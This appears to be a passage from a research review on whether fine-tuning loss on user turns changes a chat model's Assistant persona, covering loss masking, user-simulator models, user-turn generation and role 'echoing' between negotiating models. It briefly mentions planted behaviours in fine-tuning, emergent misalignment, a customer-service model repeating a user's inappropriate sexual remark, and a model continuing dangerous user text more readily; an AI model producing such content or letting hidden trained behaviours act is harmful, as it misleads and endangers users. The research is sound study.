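An appendix to *Stranger, Fan, or Peer?* (Occhipinti, Nissim and Guerini, 2026) contains the comparison that comes closest to persona. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on film dialogues with a short first-person biography of each character. They then had pairs of characters talk to each other for eight turns and asked a judge, another fine-tuned language model, to pick the biography of one speaker, called the target, out of three. They also counted the dialogues in which a speaker's turns contained a rare word from a biography, as a sign of copying.

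One version of the model learned from every token in the training text. The other learned only from the target's final turn.

| Measure | Loss on all text | Loss on final turn only |
|---|---|---|
| Target's biography copied into the target's turns | 2.95% | 2.65% |
| Target's biography leaking into the other speaker's turns | 2.63% | 1.90% |
| Other speaker's biography leaking into the target's turns | 1.35% | 1.69% |
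| Judge's accuracy, other speaker's turns and biography hidden | 0.712 | 0.672 |
| Judge's accuracy, only the other speaker's turns visible | 0.782 | 0.782 |
| Judge's accuracy, other speaker's turns and biography visible | 0.840 | 0.831 |

The leakage figures don't clearly support carry-over. Without the mask, more of the target's biography turned up in the other speaker's turns, but leakage in the other direction fell. Both speakers could see both biographies in this comparison, so if the unmasked model were confusing the two, leakage should have risen in both directions. Occhipinti and colleagues generated 4,375 dialogues with each model, which makes the unmasked and masked counts 115 and 83 in the first direction, and 59 and 74 in the second. The totals are 174 for the unmasked model and 157 for the masked one, a gap of about one standard error if we treat the dialogues as independent.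 Occhipinti and colleagues don't report a significance test.

The difference in the judge's accuracy is harder to attribute to chance in the sample of dialogues. Given only the target's own words, the judge identified the target in about 175 more dialogues when the model had trained without the mask. Copying of rare words appeared in only 13 more dialogues, so it can explain very little of this increase, although the measure misses paraphrase. Taken at face value, the result counts against the idea that learning to write both speakers makes them harder to tell apart, since the target became slightly easier to recognise.

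Still, the two versions differ in other ways besides whether the loss includes the other speaker's text. The unmasked loss also covered the biographies, so that model was trained to write them out, which could explain both the extra copying and the more recognisable characters. The masked loss covered only one turn in each example, leaving out the target's earlier turns as well as the other speaker's. The experiment used one 8B model and one random seed, and a second training run might have changed the figures as much as the mask did. Either kind of fine-tuning also had a far larger effect than the choice between them. Before fine-tuning, the model copied from the target's biography in 42% of dialogues.

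The characters are also temporary, set up by a biography in the prompt, whereas a chat model's Assistant persona comes from extensive training and needs no description. That persona may be harder to shift than a film character, or the effect may take a different form. We can't tell which from this experiment.

### The advice to mask

Sam Marks, who co-wrote *The Persona Selection Model*, advises researchers to mask everything except the assistant's responses. In a forum post, *When doing supervised fine-tuning on chat data*, he calls training on whole transcripts by far the most common mistake he sees in empirical alignment research and says it comes up in almost every project he supervises. He reasons that researchers usually want the model to give a certain kind of response to a certain kind of query and don't need it to write the queries.

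Guides for developers give similar reasons. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), loss on the prompt wastes training signal and can make the model memorise prompts. *What Broke & Why* warns that agents trained on text from their environment learn to hallucinate such text, for example by making up the result of a search.

Someone replying to Marks's post tells a story from 2021 about a friend who had trained a customer-service model without masking the user's text. During a demonstration to a potential customer, the model made an extremely inappropriate sexual comment. The friend eventually worked out that a user had once said this to the model.

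This is the most vivid reported example of an assistant producing a user's words, but it is a second-hand account of one remark. The model may have memorised a line without becoming any more like the person who wrote it. We also don't know how the software marked the turns. If the role markers were weak, a model from 2021 could have been writing the next user message instead of a reply. There was no identical model trained with the mask for comparison, though one would have helped to settle this.

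Another reply describes a subtler case. An interpretability tool, which reads a model's internal activity, showed that a model made oddly strong predictions about how the human would behave before the human had written anything. The cause was training without the mask. The commenter points out that asking the model to write some user turns would have revealed the same thing. The training had changed the model's predictions about the user, but the commenter doesn't mention any change in the assistant, so the two roles may have stayed quite separate.

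Another commenter doubts that training on both sides of the conversation is a mistake in practice, since models often improve when they also train on a related task, which is the reason for pre-training. Marks replies that he was mainly thinking of research, and that he would be "mildly surprised (but not shocked)" if it often caused strange effects in ordinary commercial use. This is a much weaker claim than the post seems to make. A researcher who is trying to give a model one specific behaviour has reason enough to mask the user's text, whether or not the assistant's persona would change, because anything else the model learns gets in the way.

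One researcher in the discussion has found it easier to train a model with a planted behaviour, without damaging its other abilities, when the mask is on. The researcher suggests that the fine-tuning method may be partly responsible. Many researchers use LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, and predicting irrelevant text may use up the added weights' limited capacity. Long system prompts that recur in many transcripts could make this worse. If this is right, some of the harm people attribute to user turns comes from repeated system prompts. Occhipinti and colleagues also used LoRA, and their unmasked model was also trained to predict the biographies.

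Someone in the thread also asks whether the mask really keeps all of the user's text out of the loss. Assistants often quote the user's message, and the loss counts those quotations as the assistant's text. The person suspects that this mainly teaches the model to copy text it can already see, which may not make it good at writing a user's message from scratch.

### Why test scores can't fill the gap

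Most of the benchmarks in these studies don't test what a model says about itself. For example, a model could tell people that it grew up in Leeds and has two sisters without losing marks on a multiple-choice exam.

Benchmarks with a judge are more sensitive to a model's manner, but a higher score is hard to interpret. Huerta-Enochian and Ko note, for example, that AlpacaEval tends to favour long replies. A judge might also favour warm or agreeable replies, so a more sycophantic model could win more often, though it could lose if the judge valued candour. The doubled win rates that Shi and colleagues report therefore don't show whether the model became more sycophantic, more candid or neither.

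TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, seems a closer but still imperfect stand-in for sycophancy, because a model can repeat a popular myth without the cue from the user that sycophancy requires. Its results on the mask are also inconsistent. With the reversed dataset, Huerta-Enochian and Ko found that scores on the free-text version peaked at a small prompt weight, while multiple-choice scores kept rising until the weight was close to 1.

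The training data are also a problem. An OpenAI model wrote both the prompts and the responses in Alpaca, the source of several of these datasets, and the average prompt in the original version is about 20 tokens long. A model trained to predict these prompts learns to imitate another model's idea of a brief request, and sees almost no text that reflects a real person's life or mood. Huerta-Enochian and Ko planned to release their 60 models, so someone could easily ask them questions about identity. But if the answers didn't vary with the prompt weight, this might only mean that the prompts expressed no personality for the models to learn.

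Researchers who do study persona have tended not to vary the loss mask. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tries to build a persona into the model during pre-training, and its fine-tuning loss covers only the assistant's text, which is 76 million of the 145 million tokens in the standard mixture. *TAME* (2026) does vary the mask to find out which tokens cause emergent misalignment, but it examines only tokens in the assistant's responses.

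An existing behavioural test would suit the missing experiment. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) gives a model an unfinished user message in which a coin toss decides whether the user will ask for a harmless task or a harmful one, then has the model predict how the coin landed. Base models mostly treat the coin as fair, but most of the post-trained models tested assign a higher probability to the result that leads to the harmless task, so the Assistant's preference affects their predictions of what the user will write. Further fine-tuning on harmful advice in the assistant's turns weakened or reversed this bias.

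A researcher could give the same test to two models that differ only in whether the loss includes the user's text. This would show whether training on user turns brings the model's predictions for the coin back to even odds. If it did, the Assistant's preferences would have less influence on the user's text. The researcher could then ask both models who they are, to see whether the user's traits had affected the Assistant's.

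## What becomes of a model trained to be the user?

Some developers compute the loss only on user turns to train a user language model, usually to stand in for people when testing or training assistants. This is the extreme case for persona, because if learning to predict users changes how a model writes, the change should be largest in these models.

### Flipping the dialogue

Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, started with WildChat, a public collection of conversations between ChatGPT and people in 192 countries. They removed near-duplicates, including one prompt template that appeared in 81,196 conversations, and split the data by person so that nobody appeared in both the training and test sets. This left 343,951 conversations for training.

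Each conversation with K user turns became K + 1 training examples. In the first K, the model had to write the next user message given everything before it. In the last, the user had no more messages, and the correct output was a special end-of-conversation token. About a third of the 1,047,930 examples therefore taught the model only when to end the conversation.

The model is also given a short statement of what the user wants, which GPT-4o wrote by summarising the real conversation. The statement includes the goal so that researchers can direct the model towards a particular task, but leaves out the details because the model would otherwise just repeat them. Naous and colleagues trained all the weights of two Llama base models in this way, and called the results UserLM-1b and UserLM-8b.

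The first test measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average error per token. A model with a perplexity of 5.6 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 5.6 equally likely tokens. On users' messages from the WildChat test set, UserLM-8b scored 5.60 and the ordinary chat model Llama3-8b-Instruct scored 26.19 when neither was told the user's intent. On PRISM, a separate collection of conversations, they scored 14.92 and 40.25, so UserLM-8b had learned more than the habits of WildChat's users.

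They then had the models write user turns. The table compares GPT-4o, prompted to play a user, with two versions of the 8b user model. One started from the base model and the other from Llama3-8b-Instruct, which had already been trained as an assistant.

| Measure | GPT-4o playing a user | User model, from Instruct | User model, from base | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words across opening messages | 74.42% | 89.04% | 94.55% | 94.01% |
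| Overlap with the wording of the stated intent (lower is better) | 7.68% | 8.88% | 2.69% | 1.68% |
| Ending the conversation when the real user did (F1 score) | 1.38 | 56.96 | 63.54 | – |
| Rated human-written by an AI-text detector | 3.31% | 56.54% | 80.21% | 90.15% |
| Keeping to the user role | 38.85% | 95.45% | 93.95% | – |
| Keeping to the intent | 70.95% | 97.75% | 94.65% | – |

In the test of the user role, a user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. The model being tested then writes the user's next message, and fails if it offers an answer. GPT-4o failed in most cases, despite instructions to act as the user. In the test of intent, the assistant can't answer a question and proposes a different topic, and the model passes if it sticks to the user's original intent.

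These tests are good at showing whether a model lapses into helping, but less good at showing whether it resembles a person. A model could pass the first by writing something irrelevant, and a real user who knew the answer might well share it.

UserLM-8b also needed many constraints in longer conversations. When Naous and colleagues used it to simulate people seeking help with coding and maths problems, they stopped it from starting a message with "I", "You" or "Here", prevented it from ending the conversation, and discarded messages that were too long, too short or repeated. GPT-4o, as the assistant, scored 57.4% with this simulated user and 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user. Naous and colleagues attribute the lower score to UserLM-8b being a more realistic user, but part of the gap may be because UserLM-8b revealed only about 76% of the information in the task, compared with roughly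 85% for GPT-4o.

### When the user starts answering

A year later, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) tested UserLM-8b again in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*. They list three common errors in models fine-tuned on user turns: copying the stated intent, repeating an earlier message, and switching from user to assistant mid-message. UserLM-8b avoided all three in only 47.6% of its conversations. The check is imperfect, since real conversations passed it 87.9% of the time, and the paper doesn't give a separate rate for switching roles. Still, it is striking that models trained only on users' words write the assistant's often enough for this to be listed as a common error. It is the reverse of the slip discussed so far.

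The training data may be part of the cause. Some people in WildChat paste an entire chat history into their first message, including the speaker labels. A model trained to predict such a message learns to write both sides of a conversation inside a user turn. Gul and colleagues added a step to the earlier recipe that removed conversations whose first message contained labels such as "User:" and "Assistant:". Their model, trained on user turns alone, passed the check 75.9% of the time. They also made other changes, such as dropping conversations with a single user turn, so the filter may not account for all of the improvement. But an ordinary chat model trained with user-token loss on unfiltered logs would learn from the same pasted transcripts.

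Gul and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to make the error costly. Their reward for a simulated conversation was

r = r_quality · (r_coverage + r_naturalness + r_termination)

where r_quality is 0 if the model makes any of the three errors and 1 otherwise. The other terms reward conveying the task, sounding like a real user and stopping at the right time, but a model that switches roles gets nothing for any of them. The pass rate rose to 89.8%. So a user model can be trained out of most of these errors, although the instability is a reminder that learning one speaker's text doesn't automatically give a network a firm sense of whose turn it is.

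### Does being an assistant get in the way?

Two findings from Naous and colleagues bear directly on persona. The first is that a base model makes a better starting point for simulating users than a trained assistant. After identical training on more than a million examples of user behaviour, the 8b model that had started as an assistant still showed the effects of its earlier training. It sounded much less human than the version that had started as a base model, and it borrowed more of its wording from the stated intent. Its perplexity on PRISM was 27.25, compared with 14.92 or lower for the version from the base model.

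The evidence is weaker for the second finding, that better assistants make worse simulated users. In the published results, GPT-4o beats the smaller GPT-4o-mini on three of the six measures and loses on the other three. Llama3-8b-Instruct and the smaller 1b model also split the measures evenly, though two of the larger model's wins are by less than a tenth of a point. Both larger models did worse at keeping to the user role, where GPT-4o scored 38.85% and GPT-4o-mini scored 80.20%. That matters for persona, but it is only one test, and larger models may slip into answering more often because they are more likely to know the answer.

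Newer models don't follow the pattern either. Of the six assistants that Gul and colleagues prompted to play users, GPT-5.6-Sol produced the most natural conversations, and Llama-3.1-8B was among the worst. But only 10.2% of GPT-5.6-Sol's conversations fooled at least one of three detectors, compared with 50.2% for UserLM-8b. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 both outscored the best previously released user simulator on a broad index that also covers role play and judgement, but an earlier 8B simulator beat both on the conversational part. A fairer claim is that becoming a better assistant does little to make a model a better user.

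The evidence is also mixed on whether larger assistants make worse user models. In the experiments by Naous and colleagues, starting from the 8b assistant gave a worse user model than starting from the 1b assistant. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, found the opposite trend with a different measure. They made user models from Qwen2.5 assistants of three sizes, then used each to train a small assistant by reinforcement learning. The trained assistant beat its original version in 67.9% of comparisons after training with the 7B user model, 68.4% with the 14B and 75.0% with the 32B. Larger models are usually better assistants, so if assistant training were a serious obstacle, we might expect the largest to make the least useful user model.

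### Opposed roles, or text unlike a person's?

Naous and colleagues conclude that a base model is neutral and that post-training can move it towards "distinct and opposing roles". If the roles are opposed, training on user turns should weaken the Assistant. In the earlier formula for one training step, this means that adjustments that improve predictions of users would tend to make the assistant's replies worse.

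Developers often train assistants on text that other models wrote, which is polished, complete and unlike what people type. Naous and colleagues also suggest that an assistant might make a poor user simply because it has seen so much of this text. In that case, there would be no particular conflict between helping and asking for help.

Their own comparison of starting points favours the second explanation. If the two roles were opposed, a former assistant should be more likely to break the user role or give up on the user's goal, but it did slightly better on both tests than the model trained from the base (95.45% against 93.95%, and 97.75% against 94.65%). The remaining traces of its earlier training were mostly stylistic. The 1b models show much the same pattern.

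Before user training, the 8b base model was worse at predicting WildChat users than the Instruct model, with a perplexity of 98.29 against 26.19. By this measure it started further from real users, yet it ended up closer to them after training. It probably started behind because it had never learned the chat format, while the Instruct model had. Once both had learned the format, the base model could benefit from its familiarity with ordinary human writing.

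*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this problem by giving base models the dialogue as plain text. It compares seven base models with their post-trained versions. Each model received a score from 0 to 1 for how closely a set of its messages matched a set of real ones. The larger base models scored 0.95 to 0.97 on two collections of chatbot conversations and on Reddit threads, while the post-trained models scored substantially lower on all three.

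The Reddit result is the most useful for this question because those threads contain only people talking to each other, with no user role for the Assistant to oppose. Assistant training seems to make a model worse at sounding like people in general, not just users. This fits both the explanation from unlike text and the hypothesis that the Assistant comes to dominate every other character. The latter would be a broader kind of competition than Naous and colleagues describe.

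Evidence from a model's internal activity seems to give more support to the idea that the user and assistant roles are opposed. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a Qwen chat model reflect on the same conversations first as the user and then as the assistant. They subtracted the average activity for the assistant role from the average for the user role, which gave a direction pointing from assistant to user. Most of the 20 assistant-like traits they tested, such as being cooperative or accommodating, pointed the other way. But the opposition was modest, and a direction calculated this way will tend to point away from assistant-like traits whether or not the roles compete during training. The study also used an existing chat model and did not train it on user turns.

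Chatterjee and colleagues trained base models only on prompts, and the models became better at following instructions. If the user and assistant roles were strictly opposed, these models should also have become worse at following them.

On balance, there is good evidence that assistant training leaves a model with an unlifelike style, but little evidence that the assistant and user roles compete. No one appears to have run a direct test, which would train two assistants from the same base model, one on replies written by people and the other on replies written by a model, and then train both on the same user turns. If the roles compete, both should imitate users poorly. If the problem is the style learned from model-written replies, only the second should.

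### One user or many?

Training on user turns may not produce a single "User" persona, because users are many different people, while the Assistant is one character. UserLM-8b is given a description of its task but, as *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) points out, no information about which individual it is supposed to be.

Kang and colleagues make this idea precise. Let c be the conversation so far, u the next message and z the speaker's identity and state of mind. The chance of each message is then an average over the people who might be speaking:

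p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

They call a model that matches this average well a persona mixture model, and argue that base models are the best examples we have. If the context contains little about the speaker, the model draws on a wide range of people. A few lines from a particular person narrow the range. In their account, assistant training fixes the personality in z at nearly the same value whatever the context. User-token loss would then train a model to keep the range wide, rather than pull the Assistant towards one new character. It could still make the Assistant less consistent if that breadth extended to the assistant's turns.

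Kang and colleagues give an example from a travel-planning task in which the simulated user has a private list of wishes and the other speaker opens with "Hi, how are you doing today?" The real person and the base model both reply that they are fine. The post-trained model also replies that it is fine, but then adds a request for places that are COVID-friendly and have outdoor seating. Across model families, post-trained models expressed 2.8 to 6.6 wishes per message, compared with about one for base models and for people.

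Base models wander off the subject, so Kang and colleagues also tried a tandem model, in which a base model writes several candidate messages and a post-trained model picks one but cannot edit it. The result matched human text about as well as the base model alone and came closer to people in the order of moves such as making requests and giving information. The two networks share no weights and neither is trained further, so nothing can carry over between the roles, and the post-trained model influences the user only through its choice of message.

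*UserLM-R1* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses one network for both roles and relies on instructions and training to separate them. The starting points are Qwen3 models that already work as assistants. Each simulated user has a fixed profile of background and personality, and a changing one of current goals, trust and patience. Before speaking, the model writes private reasoning about what the other side wants and what to do next. The fine-tuning loss covers both the reasoning and the user's message, and reinforcement learning follows.

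*UserLM-R1* tests its user model on 220 conversations in which a sales or service agent tries tricks such as false urgency. The 8B model's score for robotic tone, where lower is better, fell from 86.4 to 14.1 over the whole process. But the original Qwen model, with no training on user turns, scored 31.4 when it reasoned before replying. Much of an assistant's apparent inability to be a user may therefore be a default that can be overridden. However, GPT-4o did the scoring, and Gul and colleagues found that rewarding a user model for high scores from a model judge made its conversations easier to tell from real ones. The training conversations were also synthetic, so the results are better evidence about playing an assigned part than about absorbing the habits of real people.

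*HumanLM* (2026) argues that supervised fine-tuning on real people's responses mostly captures surface language and misses more important things about the people who wrote them. If so, training an assistant to predict user turns might change its phrasing well before it changes its beliefs or how it describes itself.

A separate user model can still change an assistant through conversation. Suh and colleagues trained copies of the same 3B assistant with different simulated users and had 283 people compare the results. One copy trained with a user model that had learned from real users' messages, and people preferred it to the original assistant 58.1% of the time. They preferred the copy trained with a role-playing chat model 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. The user model's weights were kept separate from the assistant's, so the improvement came entirely from the kind of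 simulated user the assistant trained with. Experiments on user-token loss need to rule out this effect, for example by giving every model the same later training.

### Back under the assistant label

No one seems to have published a test of what a user language model says about itself, or of how it behaves when put back under the assistant label. Researchers study whether these models make convincing users, which doesn't require knowing what they would write as the Assistant.

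The nearest measurements concern personas that researchers supply. In *UserLM-R1*, persona fidelity means matching the assigned profile. In *Persona Dropout Makes Robust User Simulators*, Choi describes the profile as an identity card that can be swapped to get a different user. Choi improved a simulator by hiding parts of the profile during training. Neither paper measures who the model would say it was without a profile. Naous and colleagues expect UserLM-8b to produce toxic language much as a base model would, because it never had the usual safety training, but this prediction is about its output in general rather than its persona.

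The missing test would be easy to run because Suh and colleagues have released their user models, including one made by training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with the loss on user messages and the tokens that end them. A researcher could have that model and the original Qwen model reply under the assistant label, and ask both who they are, whether they have a body and what they did yesterday. The test would also need a control model trained for just as long on unrelated human writing, since long training on almost anything might weaken the Assistant persona.

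If the user model began to claim a job and a family while the control did not, that would be the first direct evidence of users' traits carrying over. It still wouldn't show that user-token loss has this effect in ordinary fine-tuning, which also trains the assistant's turns and would probably counteract the change. A null result would be more informative, because if training only on user turns leaves the Assistant's self-description intact, adding a little user-token loss to normal training is unlikely to change it.

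Comparing UserLM-8b's replies under the assistant label with those of its original base model would show how much of a character a network can pick up from text it isn't trained to predict. UserLM-8b started from that base model, so it had no trained Assistant to lose. During training it processed hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT conversations, but it was never trained to write ChatGPT's side.

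## What does a model trained only on assistant turns write as the user?

Unlike UserLM-8b, which learned only the user's side of its conversations, most chat models learn only the assistant's side in post-training. Any skill they have at writing as a user must come from pre-training or be a by-product of learning to write as the assistant. Researchers can test this skill with user-turn generation, in which they append the marker that opens a user turn to an assistant's reply and let the model continue.

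A model trained only on assistant turns should write like a plausible user if it keeps the two roles separate, and more like the Assistant if masking user turns lets the Assistant persona dominate. Developers rarely publish enough detail to confirm that they masked user turns at every stage, so tests of released models show the effect of the usual training process as a whole, not of masking alone.

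### The message after the answer

In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) had 11 open-weight models each answer questions from five benchmarks and then write the user's next message. The models were eight Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 397 billion parameters, OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, and GLM-4.7. The benchmarks included GSM8K (school maths problems), GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) and IFBench (instructions that a program can check).

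A message counted as a genuine follow-up if it referred to, reacted to or built on something specific in the conversation. Repeating the question, continuing as the assistant and posing a new task all counted as failures. GPT-5.4 mini judged the messages and agreed with human annotators 90.5% of the time (κ = 0.726, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). A smaller judge used at first had a κ of only 0.311. On conversations with real follow-ups, the smaller judge classified 26.6% of messages overall as genuine follow-ups, while GPT-5.4 mini classified 18.5% that way, so small differences between models may depend on the judge.

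Under greedy decoding, where the software always picks the most probable next token, none of the eight Qwen3.5 models writes a genuine follow-up more than 1% of the time, and five never do. Their accuracy on GSM8K, by contrast, rises from 41.6% for the smallest model to 96.8% for the largest. The rates of genuine follow-ups are much higher at a temperature of 1, where the software draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities.

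| Model | GSM8K accuracy | Follow-ups on GSM8K, greedy → temperature 1 | On GPQA Diamond | On IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 41.6% | 1.0% → 13.7% | 0.5% → 16.2% | 3.0% → 27.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89.5% | 0.5% → 7.7% | 13.1% → 19.7% | 2.0% → 36.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 95.8% | 0.0% → 22.0% | 1.5% → 35.9% | 1.0% → 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 95.9% | 0.0% → 3.3% | 0.0% → 3.5% | 0.7% → 25.3% |
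| Qwen3.5-397B | 96.8% | 0.8% → 18.0% | 0.5% → 12.1% | 9.7% → 43.7% |

Larger models don't reliably do better. At temperature 1, the 122B model does worse than the 0.8B model on all three benchmarks. The gpt-oss results are also uneven, with the larger model reaching only 0.1% on GSM8K at temperature 1 and the smaller one reaching 47% on GPQA Diamond.

Greedy decoding exaggerates the problem because a question can be copied in only one way, while a person could respond to an answer in many ways. At temperature T, the software reshapes the model's probabilities:

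p_T(token) ∝ p(token)^(1/T)

Suppose the model has just solved a problem that begins with "John". It gives a probability of 0.3 to starting the next user turn with "John", which would begin a copy of the problem, and 0.035 to each of 20 other words that would begin a sensible follow-up. Greedy decoding picks the most likely word, so it copies the problem every time. Sampling produces a follow-up about 2% of the time at temperature 0.3, 48% at 0.7 and 70% at 1.

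A model could therefore score zero under greedy decoding even though it usually expects a follow-up. Qwen3.5-27B doesn't usually expect one, since 78% of its user turns on GSM8K still fail at temperature 1, but its rates climb in a similar way (0%, 0.1%, 4.5% and 22% at the same four settings). The sampled results better reflect what training has taught a model about users, because the loss rewards accurate probabilities and not just a good first choice.

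### Copying, planning and silence

The model families also fail in different ways. The next table sorts the messages they wrote as the user under greedy decoding, across all five benchmarks. The Qwen3.5 column has 5,612 messages, as many as two models would produce, so it probably leaves out most of the family.

| What the model wrote as the user | Qwen3.5 | gpt-oss | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's earlier question again | 78.5% | 11.9% | 20.2% |
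| The assistant's answer again, or more of it | 0.0% | 70.2% | 23.0% |
| Planning or reasoning about the task | 0.4% | 6.8% | 43.0% |
| Almost nothing | 16.6% | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| Malformed text | 0.8% | 1.0% | 10.8% |
| An unrelated new task | 1.4% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| A plausible follow-up | 2.1% | 4.2% | 1.9% |

The second and third rows are the clearest signs of the Assistant taking over the user's turn. Together they account for 77% of gpt-oss's messages and 66% of GLM-4.7's, but less than 1% of Qwen's. In one case, gpt-oss-120b used the user's turn to check that its own answer had the required format. In another, GLM-4.7 wrote a school leaver's CV, then used the user's turn to describe the thinking process that had led to it. The percentages are approximate because the judge and the human annotators agreed on the category only 58.5% of the time.

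Qwen3.5-27B's main failure, repeating the user's earlier message, is harder to interpret. In one conversation, it worked out how many arm-wrestling matches a man had lost, then wrote the same problem again, word for word, as the next user turn. The copying may have nothing to do with a persona, because language models readily continue a repeated pattern, and the only earlier user-turn marker in that conversation came directly before the problem.

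Some of the failures might be reasonable predictions. An empty message counts as a failure, but a person who has just received the right answer to a sum may have nothing more to say. A message can also pass without sounding like a person, because the follow-up rate measures only whether the text responds to the conversation. One of gpt-oss-120b's genuine follow-ups works through the geometry of a molecule in the same private-reasoning format as its failures.

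Shekkizhar and colleagues also cut off at least the last quarter of each assistant reply before the model wrote as the user. On GSM8K, this raised GLM-4.7's follow-up rate from 1% to 55% and gpt-oss-120b's from zero to 24.2%, while Qwen3.5-27B's stayed at zero. In one example, GLM-4.7 wrote a request to complete the answer.

A second test added a generic question, such as "What do you think?", to the end of the assistant's reply. This raised gpt-oss-120b's follow-up rate on IFBench from 1.3% to 25.7%. GLM-4.7 changed 99% of its user turns, but its follow-up rate rose only from 4.7% to 5.0%. Qwen3.5-27B changed only 6.3% of its user turns. The smaller differences deserve some caution, because the paper gives gpt-oss-20b's rate on GPQA Diamond with unaltered replies as 1.0% in one table and 20.7% in another.

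### Opening messages and ordinary conversations

Chat models do much better at writing the first message of a conversation. *Magpie* (2024) describes generating training data by giving models such as Llama-3-70B-Instruct only the marker that opens a user turn. The model writes a user's request and then answers it. According to *Magpie*, the requests are high-quality even when the developer masked users' instructions during training.

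Some of these requests may be memorised. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) found that prompting a model with its chat template produces text resembling samples from its post-training data. Models reproduce training questions more often when the loss includes them, so a released model that reproduces its training prompts may have learned to predict them at some stage, which would make it less reliable evidence about masked training.

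Models also write genuine follow-ups more often when the conversation is more natural. For two more datasets, Shekkizhar and colleagues removed the last user message from existing conversations and had the model write a replacement. Qwen3.5-2B wrote a genuine follow-up in 36.7% of the health conversations in HealthBench and 19.4% of the more general ones in CoVal, compared with 1% on IFBench and 2% on GPQA Diamond.

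Informal trials with two other open-weight models show how much the results can vary. Qwen 3 32B could still continue a user's message convincingly. Given the start of a question about installing software, written in simplified English, it kept most of the writer's quirks, though the result seemed slightly more polished. It could also write in a childlike voice. When a user's message began with dangerous content, it continued the message far more readily than it would have as the assistant, but sometimes softened the user's stated purpose.

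The clearest trace of the Assistant in Qwen 3's user turns was its reasoning style. Qwen 3 often reasons before it answers, in a rambling, hesitant first person, and it sometimes wrote the same way in the middle of the user messages it generated. Google's Gemma 4 31B did much worse. In the user's turn, it either repeated one word over and over or began offering help as the assistant. Heavier post-training might explain the difference, but the evidence is a handful of examples with no count of how often each behavior occurred, and nobody varied the training to test the explanation.

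### Training the assistant changes the user

A small training experiment by Shekkizhar and colleagues gives the most direct evidence about the loss mask. They trained Qwen3.5-2B to collaborate over several turns, using about 5,000 examples built from 200 hard maths problems. In one version, the model learned to imitate the conversations, with loss only on the assistant's turns. In another, reinforcement learning rewarded replies for how well the rest of the conversation went. Neither version trained the model to write user turns.

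| Measure | Original model | Masked fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-ups on IFBench | 1.0% | 48.0% | 10.0% |
| Follow-ups on GPQA Diamond | 2.0% | 46.0% | 9.1% |
| Follow-ups on HealthBench | 36.7% | 54.4% | 46.5% |
| Follow-ups on CoVal | 19.4% | 45.2% | 29.0% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 62.9% | 40.3% | 67.4% |

So a model can get much better at responding as the user without any training loss on the user's text. On the first two benchmarks, part of the improvement might come from the assistant's replies, because a model trained to collaborate may end its answers in ways that invite a response. That can't explain the gains on HealthBench and CoVal, where the assistant's replies were fixed in advance.

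Masked fine-tuning also made the model much worse at maths, so it may have weakened earlier learned behaviours generally, including copying the question. The researchers did not train a third version with loss on both user and assistant turns, so we don't know how much user-token loss would have added or whether it would have changed the assistant.

### A coin toss that favours the Assistant

The Assistant can affect a user turn even when the text reads like a normal user's message. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message saying that a coin toss would decide the assistant's task. Heads meant calculating the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails meant writing a program to help cause mass harm. The message stopped just as the coin landed. Claude continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

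Nguyen's coin test, described earlier, has the same design. In the original test, Marks and colleagues paired each of five tasks that Claude tends to prefer with each of five that it tends to avoid. They used each pair twice, swapping which task was heads, to rule out a simple bias towards the word "heads". Across these 50 versions, Claude gave its preferred outcome a much higher probability, while its base model usually stayed near 50%.

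Marks and colleagues consider several explanations. The network itself may have acquired preferences that match the Assistant's, and may act on them whoever is speaking. It may instead have learned to predict situations that turn out the way the Assistant would like. Or the Assistant's traits may have become more likely in all the text the model writes, which is the persona leakage discussed earlier. They think the experiment gives little reason to favour any one of these.

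A more ordinary possibility is that the model has learned that users request harmless tasks more often than harmful ones. But this doesn't easily explain why fine-tuning on harmful advice in the assistant's turns weakened or reversed the bias in Nguyen's tests, so the Assistant's character probably matters too.

Moving the coin toss into a story with no assistant, where it determines what a stranger will do, could help separate the other explanations. The bias should remain if the Assistant's traits affect everything the model writes, but fade if it comes only from the model predicting that events will suit the Assistant.

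### When two models talk to each other

Assistants also confuse roles when one of them has to act as a customer. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) tested pairs of models negotiating hotel bookings, car sales and supply contracts, with one as the customer and the other as the seller. It also tested conversations between a doctor and a patient. The paper uses "echoing" to mean that a model abandons its assigned role and takes on its partner's. In one hotel booking, the customer told the hotel's agent that it had saved the offer, then asked if it could help with anything else. In another conversation, a buyer of batteries wrote a formal sales proposal to its own supplier.

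Across the three commercial settings combined, individual models' echoing rates ranged from about 5% to 70%. In individual settings, Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64% to 73% of conversations and GPT-5 in 2% to 10%. GPT-4o ranged from 17% in supply contracts to 58% in car sales. Models echoed in 32.8% of conversations on average with a reasoning mode on and 37.7% without it, and more reasoning effort made no difference. The judge's labels matched those of human reviewers on 91.1% of a sample of 150 conversations. It was stricter about what counted as echoing than the three other judges tried, so the true rates may be higher.

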